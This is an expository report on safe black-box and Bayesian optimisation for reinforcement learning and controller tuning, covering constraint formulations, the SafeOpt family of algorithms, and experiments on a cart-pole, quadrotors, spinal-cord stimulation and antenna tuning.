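# Safe black-box optimisation in reinforcement learning: how a search avoids unsafe queries

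## What makes a query unsafe, and how the limit is written down

Black-box optimisation is the search for the best input to a function that has no available formula. The only way to learn the value of an input is to try it on the real system, and each trial takes time or money, so the search has to use few trials. In safe black-box optimisation, a trial can also do harm. For example, a controller setting can drive a robot into a wall. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where some patterns help and others may hurt. Discarding a harmful input after the trial does not undo the damage, so the search has to avoid harmful inputs without first trying them to find out which they are.

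### A robot as a black box

The example throughout is the cart-pole, a small robot used in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026). Bayesian optimisation is black-box search guided by a statistical model of the results so far. The robot is a cart on a rail that has to keep a hinged pole upright while following sudden jumps in its target position. Its controller multiplies four state variables by four weights to get the motor command. Three weights stay fixed, and the search varies the fourth between −10 and −2. Each trial lasts 30 seconds and contains three jumps, and a cost formula then turns the recorded motion into one number. The paper leaves out the equations of motion because the search never uses them. Below, x is the setting and f(x) is its score, which is the cost with its sign flipped so that higher is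 better.

In reinforcement learning, the controller is a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and x holds the policy's parameters. Learning a policy is normally a sequential problem, since each action changes the situations that come later. But the search only supplies parameters for a whole trial and receives a score, which is why Stenger and colleagues class controller tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. The two problems differ mostly in size. A hand-designed controller typically has fewer than ten parameters to tune and may need only tens of experiments, whereas a neural-network policy has thousands or millions of weights and often needs millions of interactions.

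Two runs with the same setting rarely give the same score, because the starting position, the disturbances and the sensor noise differ. A query, meaning one trial of an input, can therefore consist of several runs. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average n measurements at each setting, which divides the variance of the noise by n. On a real robot, however, testing a bad setting this way means the robot goes through the bad behaviour n times.

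### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Writing down a safety requirement takes a second function, here the slack s(x), which measures how far an input is from breaking the constraint. An input with negative slack is unsafe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, suggest using the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle over a whole run as such a measure, and point out that adding a constant to any such measure puts the limit at zero. For the cart, let the slack be its smallest distance from the end of the rail minus a margin of 10 centimetres. The problem is then to maximise f(x) subject to s(x) ≥ 0.

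Safe optimisation requires every query xₜ to satisfy s(xₜ) ≥ 0. In ordinary constrained optimisation, only the final answer has to satisfy the constraint, and the search may break it any number of times along the way. Unsafe trials are even useful there, since they show where the boundary lies.

Reinforcement learning has the same split, and much of what is called safe reinforcement learning aims only for a safe final policy, not for safety during training. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, record whether each algorithm's safety guarantee covers training or only the final policy. Among the algorithms they list that learn by interacting with the environment under a limit on expected cost, only DOPE has a guarantee that covers training.

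*Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) gives the most general statement of the problem, which is to maximise f(x) under two kinds of constraint. Feasibility constraints, gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, define which answers are usable, based on a design requirement or the range of an instrument, for example. Safety constraints, sⱼ(x) ≥ hⱼ, define which trials are harmless. An input can satisfy one kind and violate the other. A cart controller that draws too much power for the product is infeasible, but trying it only uses up a trial, while a controller that meets every design requirement may still slam the cart into the end stop. Only the safety constraints matter for what follows, and several of them can be combined into a single slack by taking the tightest: s(x) = minⱼ [sⱼ(x) − hⱼ]. In many papers, including that of Sui and colleagues, the safety function is the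 score itself, so an unsafe input is one that performs too badly.

Kim and colleagues add a limit on the number of failures allowed, which is zero in the strictest case. Where an agent moves between states, they also count an input as unsafe if the agent could not return to a safe state afterwards.

The condition "s(xₜ) ≥ 0" can still be read in two ways. Berkenkamp and colleagues apply it to the underlying function, with the noise averaged out, while Stenger and colleagues apply it to the noisy outcome of each experiment. If three runs of the same query have slacks of 6, 6 and −3 centimetres, the average is 3, so the query appears safe on the first reading, but the third run is a violation on the second.

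### Six ways to write the limit

How much harm a search may do depends on the kind of harm. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a child learning to ride a bicycle, who learns faster by falling a few times, with autonomous driving, where a failure can kill. It places an industrial drill between the two, because some settings break the bit, but a few broken bits may be acceptable if the drilling gets faster. Researchers have therefore defined several limits, and an invented log of ten cart-pole queries, each a single run, shows how they differ.

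| Query | Slack (cm) | Time inside the margin (s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 46 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 55 |
| 4 | **−2** | 3 | 63 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 52 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 60 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 66 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 58 |
| 9 | **−4** | 5 | 74 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 64 |

Queries 4 and 9 are unsafe. One of them has the highest score, so the search returns the setting from query 7 instead. T is the number of queries and N is the number of unsafe ones, so here T = 10 and N = 2.

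| Formulation | Formula | Applied to the log |
|---|---|---|
| No unsafe query, with high probability | P(s(xₜ) ≥ 0 for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | This search was one of the failures, which may occur with probability at most δ |
| Failure budget | N ≤ B | Holds for B = 2, fails for B = 1 |
| Cap on the violation rate | N/T ≤ α | Holds for α = 0.2, fails for α = 0.1 |
| Limit on expected total cost | E[Σₕ γʰcₕ] ≤ ξ for the policy x | With ξ = 1 second, query 7 is within the limit on its one run; queries 4 and 9 are over it |
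| Crash signal | z(x) is 1 (completed) or 0 (crashed); P(z(x) = 1) ≥ p | Holds if the setting from query 7 completes its runs often enough; the two crashes do not count |
| Price per unsafe query | maximise f(x̂) − λN, where x̂ is the returned setting | Cannot fail; with λ = 5 the result is 66 − 10 = 56 |

The first row is the guarantee that Sui and colleagues prove for SafeOpt, a method that grows a certified region outwards from a known safe point. The probability δ applies to the entire search rather than each query, so setting δ to 0.05 allows one search in twenty to contain one or more unsafe queries. The log of a single search therefore cannot confirm or refute the guarantee.

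A failure budget is the number of failures a search is allowed, and Marco and colleagues strictly forbid exceeding it. Kim and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule, which ends the search once it has used up the budget. With B = 2, their rule would stop this search after query 9, whereas the rule of Marco and colleagues forbids only a third failure and so allows query 10.

The cap on the rate comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023). When measurements of the slack are noisy, nobody can count the violations exactly, so the requirement weakens to P(N/T ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ. For a search of known length T, the cap is equivalent to a budget of αT violations. However, it applies only at the end of the search. In the log, the running rate was 25% after query 4 and 22% after query 9, and fell to the permitted 20% only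 with the last query. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) applies the same cap to an imagined trial of a blood-pressure drug, in which the new treatment may do worse than the standard one by more than a set tolerance 1% of the time, or ten times in a thousand treatments. Neither the budget nor the rate accounts for severity, so a slack of −4 counts the same as a slack of −40.

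Reinforcement learning most often uses the fourth row, in the setting of a constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, an agent picks an action in each state, collects a reward, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost cₕ to each step h and a limit ξ on the total. Wachi and colleagues define the task as maximising the expected sum of rewards while keeping the expected sum of costs at or below ξ. Both sums may discount later steps by a factor γ. In this report's notation, s(x) = ξ − E[Σₕ γʰcₕ], so an unsafe query is a policy whose total cost, averaged over runs, exceeds ξ.

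A policy can meet a limit on its average cost even if some of its runs are unsafe. Suppose the ten rows of the log were ten runs of the same policy, with no discounting. Its mean time inside the margin would be 0.8 seconds, so it would pass with ξ = 1, although it came too close to the end of the rail in two of the ten runs. Wachi and colleagues survey seven formulations, the strictest of which require the cost to stay within its limit with probability one, which usually reduces reward. They also show that a limit on the total cost that must hold with certainty is equivalent to a limit on each step, equal to whatever remains of the total. If the total limit is 3 and the agent has already accumulated a cost of 2, its next step may add at most 1, again without discounting.

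The probability of making at least one unsafe query is no greater than the expected number of unsafe queries, N, so P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality for unsafe states within a run, and it works equally well for queries. Keeping the expected number of unsafe queries below 0.05 therefore keeps the chance of having any below 5%. If the expected number is 2, the inequality gives no useful bound on that chance.

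A crash signal mainly changes what the search can learn. In Kim and colleagues' version, a safe query returns its slack and an unsafe one returns only −1, so the search learns that it crossed the limit but not by how much. Stenger and colleagues describe a harsher case in which a crashed experiment returns no score either, so queries 4 and 9 would show only the word "crashed". Their formula requires only that a good setting complete its runs with high enough probability. The same signal can also be combined with a budget or with the strict limit of the first row.

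The penalty per failure, λ, in the last row is the simplest way to formalise a remark by Kim and colleagues that each failure still does some harm even where a search may fail many times, as with crashes of an expensive simulation. Failures are then acceptable if the score improves enough to outweigh them. The search in the log raised the score from 40 to 66 with two failures. At λ = 5 the total penalty is 10, so the search came out ahead, but at λ = 15 it is 30, and the search would have done better to stop at query 1. Stenger and colleagues report a related practice, in which engineers give every crashed run the same bad score. This steers the search away from the crash region, but it can also create an artificial jump in the data, which the usual statistical models handle poorly.

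### Why a promise of safety needs a seed and an assumption

Suppose a search has measured the slack at a hundred settings and found it positive every time. For any setting it has not tried, some function matches all hundred measurements but is negative there. Without assumptions about the slack function, no algorithm can guarantee that a new setting is safe, and Sui and colleagues call this version of the problem "clearly a hopeless task".

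Two pieces of outside knowledge make the problem tractable. One is a safe seed, an input known to be safe before the search begins. Without it, even the first query may be unsafe. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that a seed is often easy to find in robotics, since a simulation or an engineer's experience can supply a setting that performs poorly but causes no damage. Usmanova and colleagues require slightly more, a starting point that is within the safety limit by some margin.

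The other is a limit on how fast the slack can change. Without it, the search could only repeat the seed. The standard assumption is that we know a Lipschitz constant L, the most a function can change per unit of distance between inputs: |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Suppose the cart's seed is the weight −6, its slack is 12 centimetres, and the slack changes by at most 10 centimetres per unit of weight. Then every weight within 1.2 units of the seed is safe, since 12 − 10 × 1.2 = 0. If the search now tries −7.2 and measures a slack of 5, the safe range extends another half unit, to −7.7. With noisy measurements, the search uses a cautious estimate of the slack. If a reading of 12 may be off by 2, it assumes a slack of 10 and can guarantee safety only within one unit.

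A search that moves from its seed only through safe queries cannot certify any settings that lie beyond a stretch of unsafe ones, even if those settings are better, and no refinement changes this. At most, it can find the best setting reachable from the seed through safe queries. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore takes that reachable optimum as its goal instead of the global one.

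Other assumptions can replace the seed. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (2024) assumes that danger only increases as one variable increases, and that setting this variable to zero is safe whatever the values of the others. A drug dose might behave like this. The search can then start with that variable at zero and the others at any values, so it can reasonably aim for the global safe optimum again. This still requires prior knowledge of safe inputs, but the knowledge covers a whole set of inputs rather than a single point.

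The impossibility result applies to guarantees of no unsafe queries at all. Zhang and colleagues instead guarantee a violation rate of at most α, for any α above zero and any shape of the slack function, but they still start from a known safe set. Marco and colleagues do not need a known safe set, because a search that is allowed some failures can use one to learn where queries are unsafe.

### Bounding the slack at untried settings

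A Lipschitz constant gives only a worst-case bound on how fast a function can change. Most methods of this kind also fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untried input a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Under the model, the slacks at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly any two of them are correlated. The correlation is usually high for nearby inputs and low for distant ones.

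Suppose, for example, that the model starts from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres everywhere, and the search measures a slack of 12 centimetres without noise. At a setting whose correlation with the measured one is 0.9, the predicted slack becomes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), about 4.4. The prediction minus two standard deviations is about 2, which is still positive, so a cautious search could accept the setting. At a correlation of 0.8, the prediction is 9.6 and the standard deviation is 6, which gives a lower bound of −2.4, so the search cannot try that setting yet.

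The true function should lie between μ − βσ and μ + βσ, which are called the lower and upper confidence bounds. Here β was set to 2 only for illustration. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a safety guarantee requires the bounds to hold at all inputs and all times at once. Bounds that are right 95% of the time at each point separately are much too weak, because the chance that they all hold at a hundred independent points is about 0.6%. The search queries only settings whose lower bound is at or above zero, so if the bounds hold everywhere with probability 1 − δ, every query is safe with at least that probability.

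A Gaussian process still requires an assumption about the true function. In the bounds that Fiedler and colleagues review, β depends on the noise, the data and a measure of how complicated the true function is relative to the kernel. Someone has to supply an upper bound on that measure before the search starts.

A different bound uses the smoothness constant M, the most a function's slope can change per unit of distance. If the slope of the slack at x is known, then a move of length d in a direction where the slack falls at rate r leaves a slack of at least s(x) − rd − Md²/2. At the cart's seed, the slack is 12 and falls at 2 centimetres per unit in the direction of travel. With M = 4, the bound reaches zero at d = 2, so the search can move up to 2 units. The Lipschitz constant allowed only 1.2, because that calculation assumes the steepest possible slope from the start. Usmanova and colleagues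 use the smoothness bound in LB-SGD, a method that uses a barrier function to keep each step inside the constraint. Because a black box does not return slopes, the search has to estimate them from extra queries close to x, which also have to be safe.

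## SafeOpt: growing a certified safe region from a known safe point

Confidence bounds determine which settings a search may query, but not which of them it should query next. A search that always picks the most promising one can get stuck near its seed. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015, chooses each query either to enlarge the region it can certify as safe or to narrow down the best setting within it. Its safety function is the score itself, measured against a threshold h, so the slack is s(x) = f(x) − h and the setting with the most slack is also the best one. The candidate settings form a finite list, usually a grid.

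### One round of the search

The lower and upper bounds on the slack at x are ℓ(x) and u(x), the Lipschitz constant is L, and the distance between settings x and x′ is d(x, x′). Each round has four steps.

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all measurements so far and compute μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every setting. Intersect each interval with the one from the previous round, so that ℓ(x) can only rise and u(x) can only fall.
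2. Extend the safe set. A new setting x′ joins if some setting x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0.
3. Mark the settings in the safe set that are worth a query. A possible maximiser has an upper bound at least as high as the best lower bound in the set, so it could still turn out to be the best. An expander satisfies u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ outside the set, so a good enough result there would certify something new.
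4. Query the marked setting with the widest interval, u(x) − ℓ(x).

When the search stops, it returns the setting with the highest lower bound. SafeOpt uses lower bounds to define the safe set because a lower bound that is too high can lead to an unsafe query. It uses upper bounds to identify expanders, where a bound that is too high only wastes a query.

Suppose the settings lie on a line from 0 upwards in steps of 0.05, with L = 2 and a seed at 0. A first query at the seed shows that its slack is between 0.8 and 1.0. The slack can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so every setting up to 0.8/2 = 0.4 is safe. The bounds at three of the certified settings might then look like this:

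| Setting | Bounds on the slack | Width | Possible maximiser | Farthest setting it could certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes | 0 + 1.0/2 = 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.2 + 1.2/2 = 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.5 | 1.4 | Yes | 0.4 + 1.5/2 = 1.15 |

Querying any of the three could certify a setting beyond 0.4, so all three are also expanders. The search queries 0.4 because it has the widest interval. Suppose the result narrows its slack to between 0.5 and 0.7. The safe set now reaches 0.4 + 0.5/2 = 0.65. The setting 0.4 is no longer a possible maximiser, because its upper bound of 0.7 is below the 0.8 already guaranteed at the seed. It is still an expander, since a slack of 0.7 would certify settings up to 0.75.

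The Gaussian process alone might still give the setting 0.65 a lower bound below zero, but the setting counts as safe because the Lipschitz constant rules out a fall of more than 0.5 over a distance of 0.25. The steps get shorter as the slack shrinks. A guaranteed slack of 0.1 certifies one more grid point, and anything less certifies none, so the search stops slightly short of the true boundary.

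SafeOpt needs to query both kinds of marked setting. Sui and colleagues compare it with Safe-UCB, a simpler rule that queries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. Settings at the edge of the safe set tend to have low scores, because scores there are close to the threshold. Safe-UCB therefore sometimes leaves them untried, never enlarges the set there, and settles on a local optimum. Querying the most uncertain setting in the whole safe set instead wastes trials on settings that can neither be the best nor help certify new ones.

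### The theorem and the reachable optimum

The guarantee rests on four assumptions. Every seed is safe, the function has Lipschitz constant L, the noise averages out to zero and stays within a known limit, and the user knows a bound B on how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. Then for any tolerance ε > 0 and any failure probability δ, the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

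- every query xₜ, from the first one on, has s(xₜ) ≥ 0;
- from some query t* on, the score of the returned setting is within ε of the best score in the ε-reachable set.

The reachable set comes from repeating one operation. Given a set S of safe settings whose slack we know to within ε, the settings we can certify are

R(S) = S ∪ {x : s(x′) − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ 0 for some x′ in S}.

The construction starts with the seed and applies R repeatedly, each time to the previous result, until no new points appear. The tolerance ε allows for noise. If the true slack at the seed above is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the first application reaches points up to (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 from the seed.

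The proof tracks the widest interval among the marked settings. While the safe set stays the same, no new settings can be marked, and repeated queries narrow the intervals of those that remain. Once all these intervals are narrower than ε, either the safe set grows or it already contains the whole ε-reachable set. Because the list of settings is finite, the safe set can grow only finitely many times, so the process ends.

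Extending the example shows why the search cannot cross an unsafe gap. Suppose that the slack reaches zero at 0.8, stays negative until 1.0, and then climbs to 2 at 2.0, the best setting on the line. A certified setting a to the left of the gap has a slack of at most 2 × (0.8 − a), because the slack is zero at 0.8 and cannot change faster than 2 per unit. Certifying 2.0 from a would require a slack of 2 × (2.0 − a), so a always falls short by at least 2.4, however often the search measures it. The search can cross the gap only if it has a seed on the far side or another source of information, such as the system's state during a run, which the later method GoSafeOpt uses. Without one of these, SafeOpt cannot detect that a better setting exists.

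The theorem also gives the number of queries that suffice. In the notation used here, t* is the smallest whole number satisfying

t*/(β²γ) ≥ C(|R| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + 1/σ²).

Here |R| is the number of settings reachable with exact measurements, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and γ is the most information that t* measurements could give about the function. The multiplier β grows during the search, since β² = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ). For 100 reachable settings, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 17,500, and t* is larger still because β²γ is well above 1. The experiments below use between 30 and 564 queries. For searches of that length, the theorem guarantees only safety, and good final scores are an empirical finding.

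### Films and recorded stimulations

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt on functions generated to satisfy its assumptions. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process on a 50 × 50 grid and ran 100 searches on each function from different safe seeds, with 100 queries per search. They estimated L from other functions drawn from the same process, which is impossible for a real system. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB very rarely queried below the threshold, and SafeOpt came closer to the reachable optimum on average. The third method, GP-UCB, is ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which queries the point with the highest upper bound, whether or not it is safe. It found settings better than the reachable optimum but made many unsafe queries.

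The film test used MovieLens-100k, a public collection of ratings from 1 to 5 that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. Each query was a recommendation, the score was the user's rating, and the threshold was the average of all ratings. The researchers extracted 20 features for each film from the ratings of one group of users. They modelled a new user's ratings as a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights, so a good rating for one film raised the predictions for similar films. Each algorithm made up to 300 recommendations, choosing only among films the user had rated.

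One search began with *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5. SafeOpt then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the threshold. GP-UCB also recommended *Star Wars*, as its first choice, but its fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below the threshold. Across the test users, GP-UCB violated the threshold much sooner than the two cautious methods, which still did so, but only very rarely. Twenty features can only approximate a person's taste, so the theorem's assumptions hold roughly at best. The test is also a poor measure of optimisation, because with only five possible ratings every algorithm soon found a top-rated film.

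The medical test used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. An array of implanted electrodes stimulates the spinal cord, and the score is the resulting activity in the leg muscles. Four numbers give the positions of the positive and negative electrodes in each configuration. Weak responses count as unsafe because bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations. The researchers also fitted the kernel to these data, which would not be possible in a search on a new patient. GP-UCB again broke the safety limit quickly. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average responses were nearly equal and clearly higher than GP-UCB's. The expanders therefore gave SafeOpt an advantage over Safe-UCB mainly on the synthetic functions.

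### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to run SafeOpt on a real robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial quadrotor, which had five seconds to move one metre to a new position and settle there. Two gains determined how strongly the controller reacted to the distance from the target and to the drone's speed. The search grid had 100 values for each gain, between −0.6 and 0.1, for a total of 10,000 combinations. They deliberately included positive gains, which are certain to crash the drone. With the seed, −0.4 for both gains, the drone flew stably but badly.

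The score penalised distance from the target, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort. As in the original SafeOpt, the only safety limit was a minimum score. The researchers expected this to exclude unstable controllers, since an unstable drone scores badly if the trial lasts long enough. They set the minimum slightly below the seed's score, because SafeOpt cannot certify any points around a seed that only just meets the limit.

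They also removed the Lipschitz constant from the algorithm, because nobody knows its value on a real robot. A guess that is too high keeps the search close to the seed, and one that is too low allows unsafe settings. In the modified version, a setting is safe if its own lower bound is at or above zero, so the kernel alone determines how far safety extends from a measured point. To test whether x is an expander, the program adds an imaginary measurement equal to u(x) to the data and checks whether any new setting would then count as safe. Each check is slow because it requires refitting the model, so the program checks only settings that are more uncertain than every possible maximiser, in order of decreasing uncertainty, and stops at the first expander it finds.

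In 30 flights, the search never queried a setting that performed below the threshold. The first queries stayed close to the seed, the next ones spread towards the edges of the safe region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains, which gave a fast and smooth response. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started at 0.1 for both gains, where the model was least certain and the controller is unstable.

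One search without unsafe queries is weak evidence for the guarantee. The researchers also fixed β at 2 instead of computing it from the theorem, a common shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues later audited. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) prove that the version without a Lipschitz constant is still safe if β has its theoretical value, but they do not prove that it explores the whole reachable set. They add that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability of each query, not of the whole search.

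### When a good score is not a safe one

Scoring well and staying safe can conflict. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of a robot whose shortest path passes close to an obstacle. The same conflict arose in their second set of drone flights, where they tuned a different controller, with a time constant that sets how quickly it reacts and a damping ratio that suppresses overshoot. The task was still a one-metre move, but the score now depended only on the distance from the target, and the safety limit was again a minimum score. Quick reactions reduce that distance, so the search, which started from a time constant of 0.9, classed values as low as 0.3 as safe. Controllers that react this quickly also amplify sensor noise. The drone crashed badly, and the researchers ended the experiment.

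The slack function measured tracking error, but the danger came from violent oscillation, so better confidence bounds would not have prevented this crash. In the earlier flights, the same kind of limit happened to work because the score included tilt and rotation.

SafeOpt-MC, the version for multiple constraints, gives each safety requirement its own slack function sᵢ(x) and its own confidence bounds, separate from those of the score. The round changes in three places:

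- A new setting joins the safe set only if every constraint passes the Lipschitz test. Different certified settings may vouch for different constraints.
- The possible maximisers depend on the bounds for the score, and the expanders on the bounds for the constraints.
- The next query is the marked setting with the widest interval for any of the functions, whether score or constraint.

The minimum of several smooth functions can have sharp corners, which a smooth kernel fits poorly, so the method does not run the old test on the tightest constraint alone, though that would be simpler. The theorem has the same form as before and guarantees that all the constraints hold at every query with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of queries that suffices changes because each query now returns several measurements and the confidence bounds must hold for all the functions at once.

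Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated the failed experiment with a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation speed. The slack was 0.5 minus the highest rotation speed in the run. A one-metre move is hard to do with a peak speed below 0.4, so the slack was typically less than 0.1, which left the search little room. This time the search stayed out of the dangerous region. By increasing the damping, it made the drone react slightly faster within the limit, which improved the score without the oscillation.

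In a further experiment, the drone had to follow a circle of one-metre radius at 1 metre per second, keep its average error below 0.2 metres and obey the rotation limit. The researchers then treated the drone's speed as a context, meaning a variable that affects the result but is not optimised by the search. They used a kernel that encodes the assumption that similar speeds give similar results, so they could use data from slow flights to certify settings at slightly higher speeds. At each step they chose the highest speed at which they could certify at least one setting with the model, and the drone safely reached 1.8 metres per second. The best controller at that speed was less aggressive than the best one at 1 metre per second. Starting at 1.8 metres per second would have required a seed for that speed, but the data from slower flights made it unnecessary.

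All of this depends on kernel settings chosen before the first flight. Bayesian optimisation often re-estimates these settings as data come in. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this because the estimates can be wrong when the search picks its own data, and the resulting bounds may then fail to contain the true function. They chose cautious values instead, which required extra flights.

The grid is another restriction, because 100 values per parameter give 10,000 combinations for two parameters and a trillion for six. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most methods of this family for needing a grid and for adding a critical parameter through the way they use assumptions about the constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues themselves describe SafeOpt-MC as mostly suited to problems with few dimensions. LB-SGD tries to overcome this limit by following estimated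 slopes.

### StageOpt: expand first, optimise afterwards

When SafeOpt-MC chooses the widest interval across all functions, its choice depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a robot hand has a temperature limit and a score that depends on grip force. The model is uncertain by 5 degrees about the temperature at one setting and by 0.2 newtons about the force at another. SafeOpt-MC compares 5 with 0.2 and tests the first setting. If the engineer had recorded the force in millinewtons, the algorithm would have compared 5 with 200 and tested the second. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions by their expected variation. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids comparing scores with constraints.

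StageOpt begins by querying only expanders, always choosing the one whose safety functions are most uncertain. When the uncertainty falls below a tolerance, or after a set number of queries, it switches to ordinary Bayesian optimisation inside the certified region. Separating the stages would also let a doctor ask a patient only whether a stimulation is comfortable during the expansion, and measure its benefit later. The second stage can use any optimiser, including one that learns from comparisons such as "this felt better than the last one" instead of numerical scores.

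StageOpt has a theorem for each stage, and each guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is that the expansion makes no unsafe query and covers the ε-reachable region after a bounded number of queries. The second is that the optimisation then comes within a chosen tolerance of the best score in that region. The chance that at least one fails can therefore be as high as 2δ. The reachable region is the same as for SafeOpt, so StageOpt cannot find a separate safe region either. It also uses queries to certify areas where the score may be poor. GoOSE, a later method, tests safety only for points the optimiser proposes.

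In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on 30 random combinations of score and safety functions, with ten seeds each and 100 queries per search. StageOpt switched to optimisation once the safe region had stopped growing for ten queries, or after 80 queries if that came first. Its safe region grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it reached good scores sooner, although the two performed similarly in one of the comparisons with a single safety function. The safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the score. StageOpt was designed for this kind of mismatch, so its advantage would probably be smaller if the functions varied by similar amounts. The team also tested a standard method for constrained problems, which controls the risk of each query separately. To keep the total risk over 100 queries to 10%, they had to limit the risk per query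 to 0.1%, which made the method too cautious to find the best setting.

The same paper reports the most demanding test of this family of methods, which involved a human patient. The patient, who had tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs), took part in 564 trials over ten weeks, aiming to regain the ability to grip. In each trial, a 32-channel electrode stimulated the spinal cord in one pattern. StageOpt chose the patterns and learned from comparisons between them, while the team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths for each pattern. None of the patterns StageOpt chose was unsafe. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the search had covered the whole safe region. From about trial 400, the fitted benefit of the chosen patterns exceeded that of the physicians' own best choice.

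The safety record is impressive for a live trial of this length, but the claim about benefit is weaker. The trial had one patient and no comparison group, and the model assumed that the patient's response to stimulation stayed constant. That response may well have changed over ten weeks of gripping exercises, in which case part of the late improvement would come from recovery or practice rather than from better stimulation patterns.

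### Antenna tuning in a simulator

In a recent application from the telecommunications company Ericsson, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, used SafeOpt-MC to tune mobile network antennas, varying the tilt in one set of searches and the horizontal width of the beam in another. For the tilt, the score was the average data rate per user. The safety constraint required a minimum number of users with an acceptable signal. Queries are slow in a live network because operators usually judge a setting by daily statistics, which allows only one query per day.

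To save queries, the researchers added a step before the search and called the resulting method CoSBO. The added step gives the model ten data points from a similar antenna elsewhere. A new antenna has no tilt data to judge similarity by, so the program compares how the antennas respond to changes in beam width and assumes that those with similar responses will also respond similarly to tilt. The model assigns more uncertainty to the borrowed points than to the antenna's own measurements, and the less similar the antennas are, the more uncertainty it assigns.

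The tests ran in Ericsson's own simulator on 15 networks, made from five artificial city maps with three levels of traffic each. Each network had ten safe starting points, and each search had 60 queries. CoSBO found the best tilt about seven queries earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which would save a week in a live network. For beam width, the two methods' results largely overlapped, with CoSBO slightly ahead on average in the early queries. When the researchers deliberately borrowed from the least similar antennas, CoSBO lost its advantage but did no worse than SafeOpt-MC. The researchers made the task easier by rescaling every function using its true minimum and maximum, which nobody knows in advance for a real antenna.

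In one search for the best beam width, the borrowed data created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all of them. Borrowed data can therefore open a region across an unsafe gap, which a single seed cannot do. But the evidence that such a region is safe comes from a different antenna. If the two antennas differ there, the first query in the new region may leave users without a signal. The published comparison reports the best score found after each query but not the number of unsafe queries, so it does not show how often this happens. As a safeguard, Castell Blasco and Bouton propose borrowing data only from antennas that meet a minimum similarity, but they have not yet added this.

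## Does the guarantee survive in practice? The 2024 audit of SafeOpt

SafeOpt's theorem holds for confidence bounds of a particular width, but the software people run uses a different width. Fiedler and colleagues examined this difference in 2024 and found that, to their knowledge, no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants had computed the width used in the theorem. They measured how often the usual substitute width leads to unsafe queries, then proposed two algorithms that do not use it.

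### How wide the bounds have to be

Fiedler and colleagues compute the multiplier β in the bounds μ ± βσ with this formula:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here R limits the size of the noise, λ is the model's assumed noise variance, and δ is the failure probability the user allows. K is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of queries so far, I is the identity matrix, and the determinant grows as data come in. B is an upper bound on the slack function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel.

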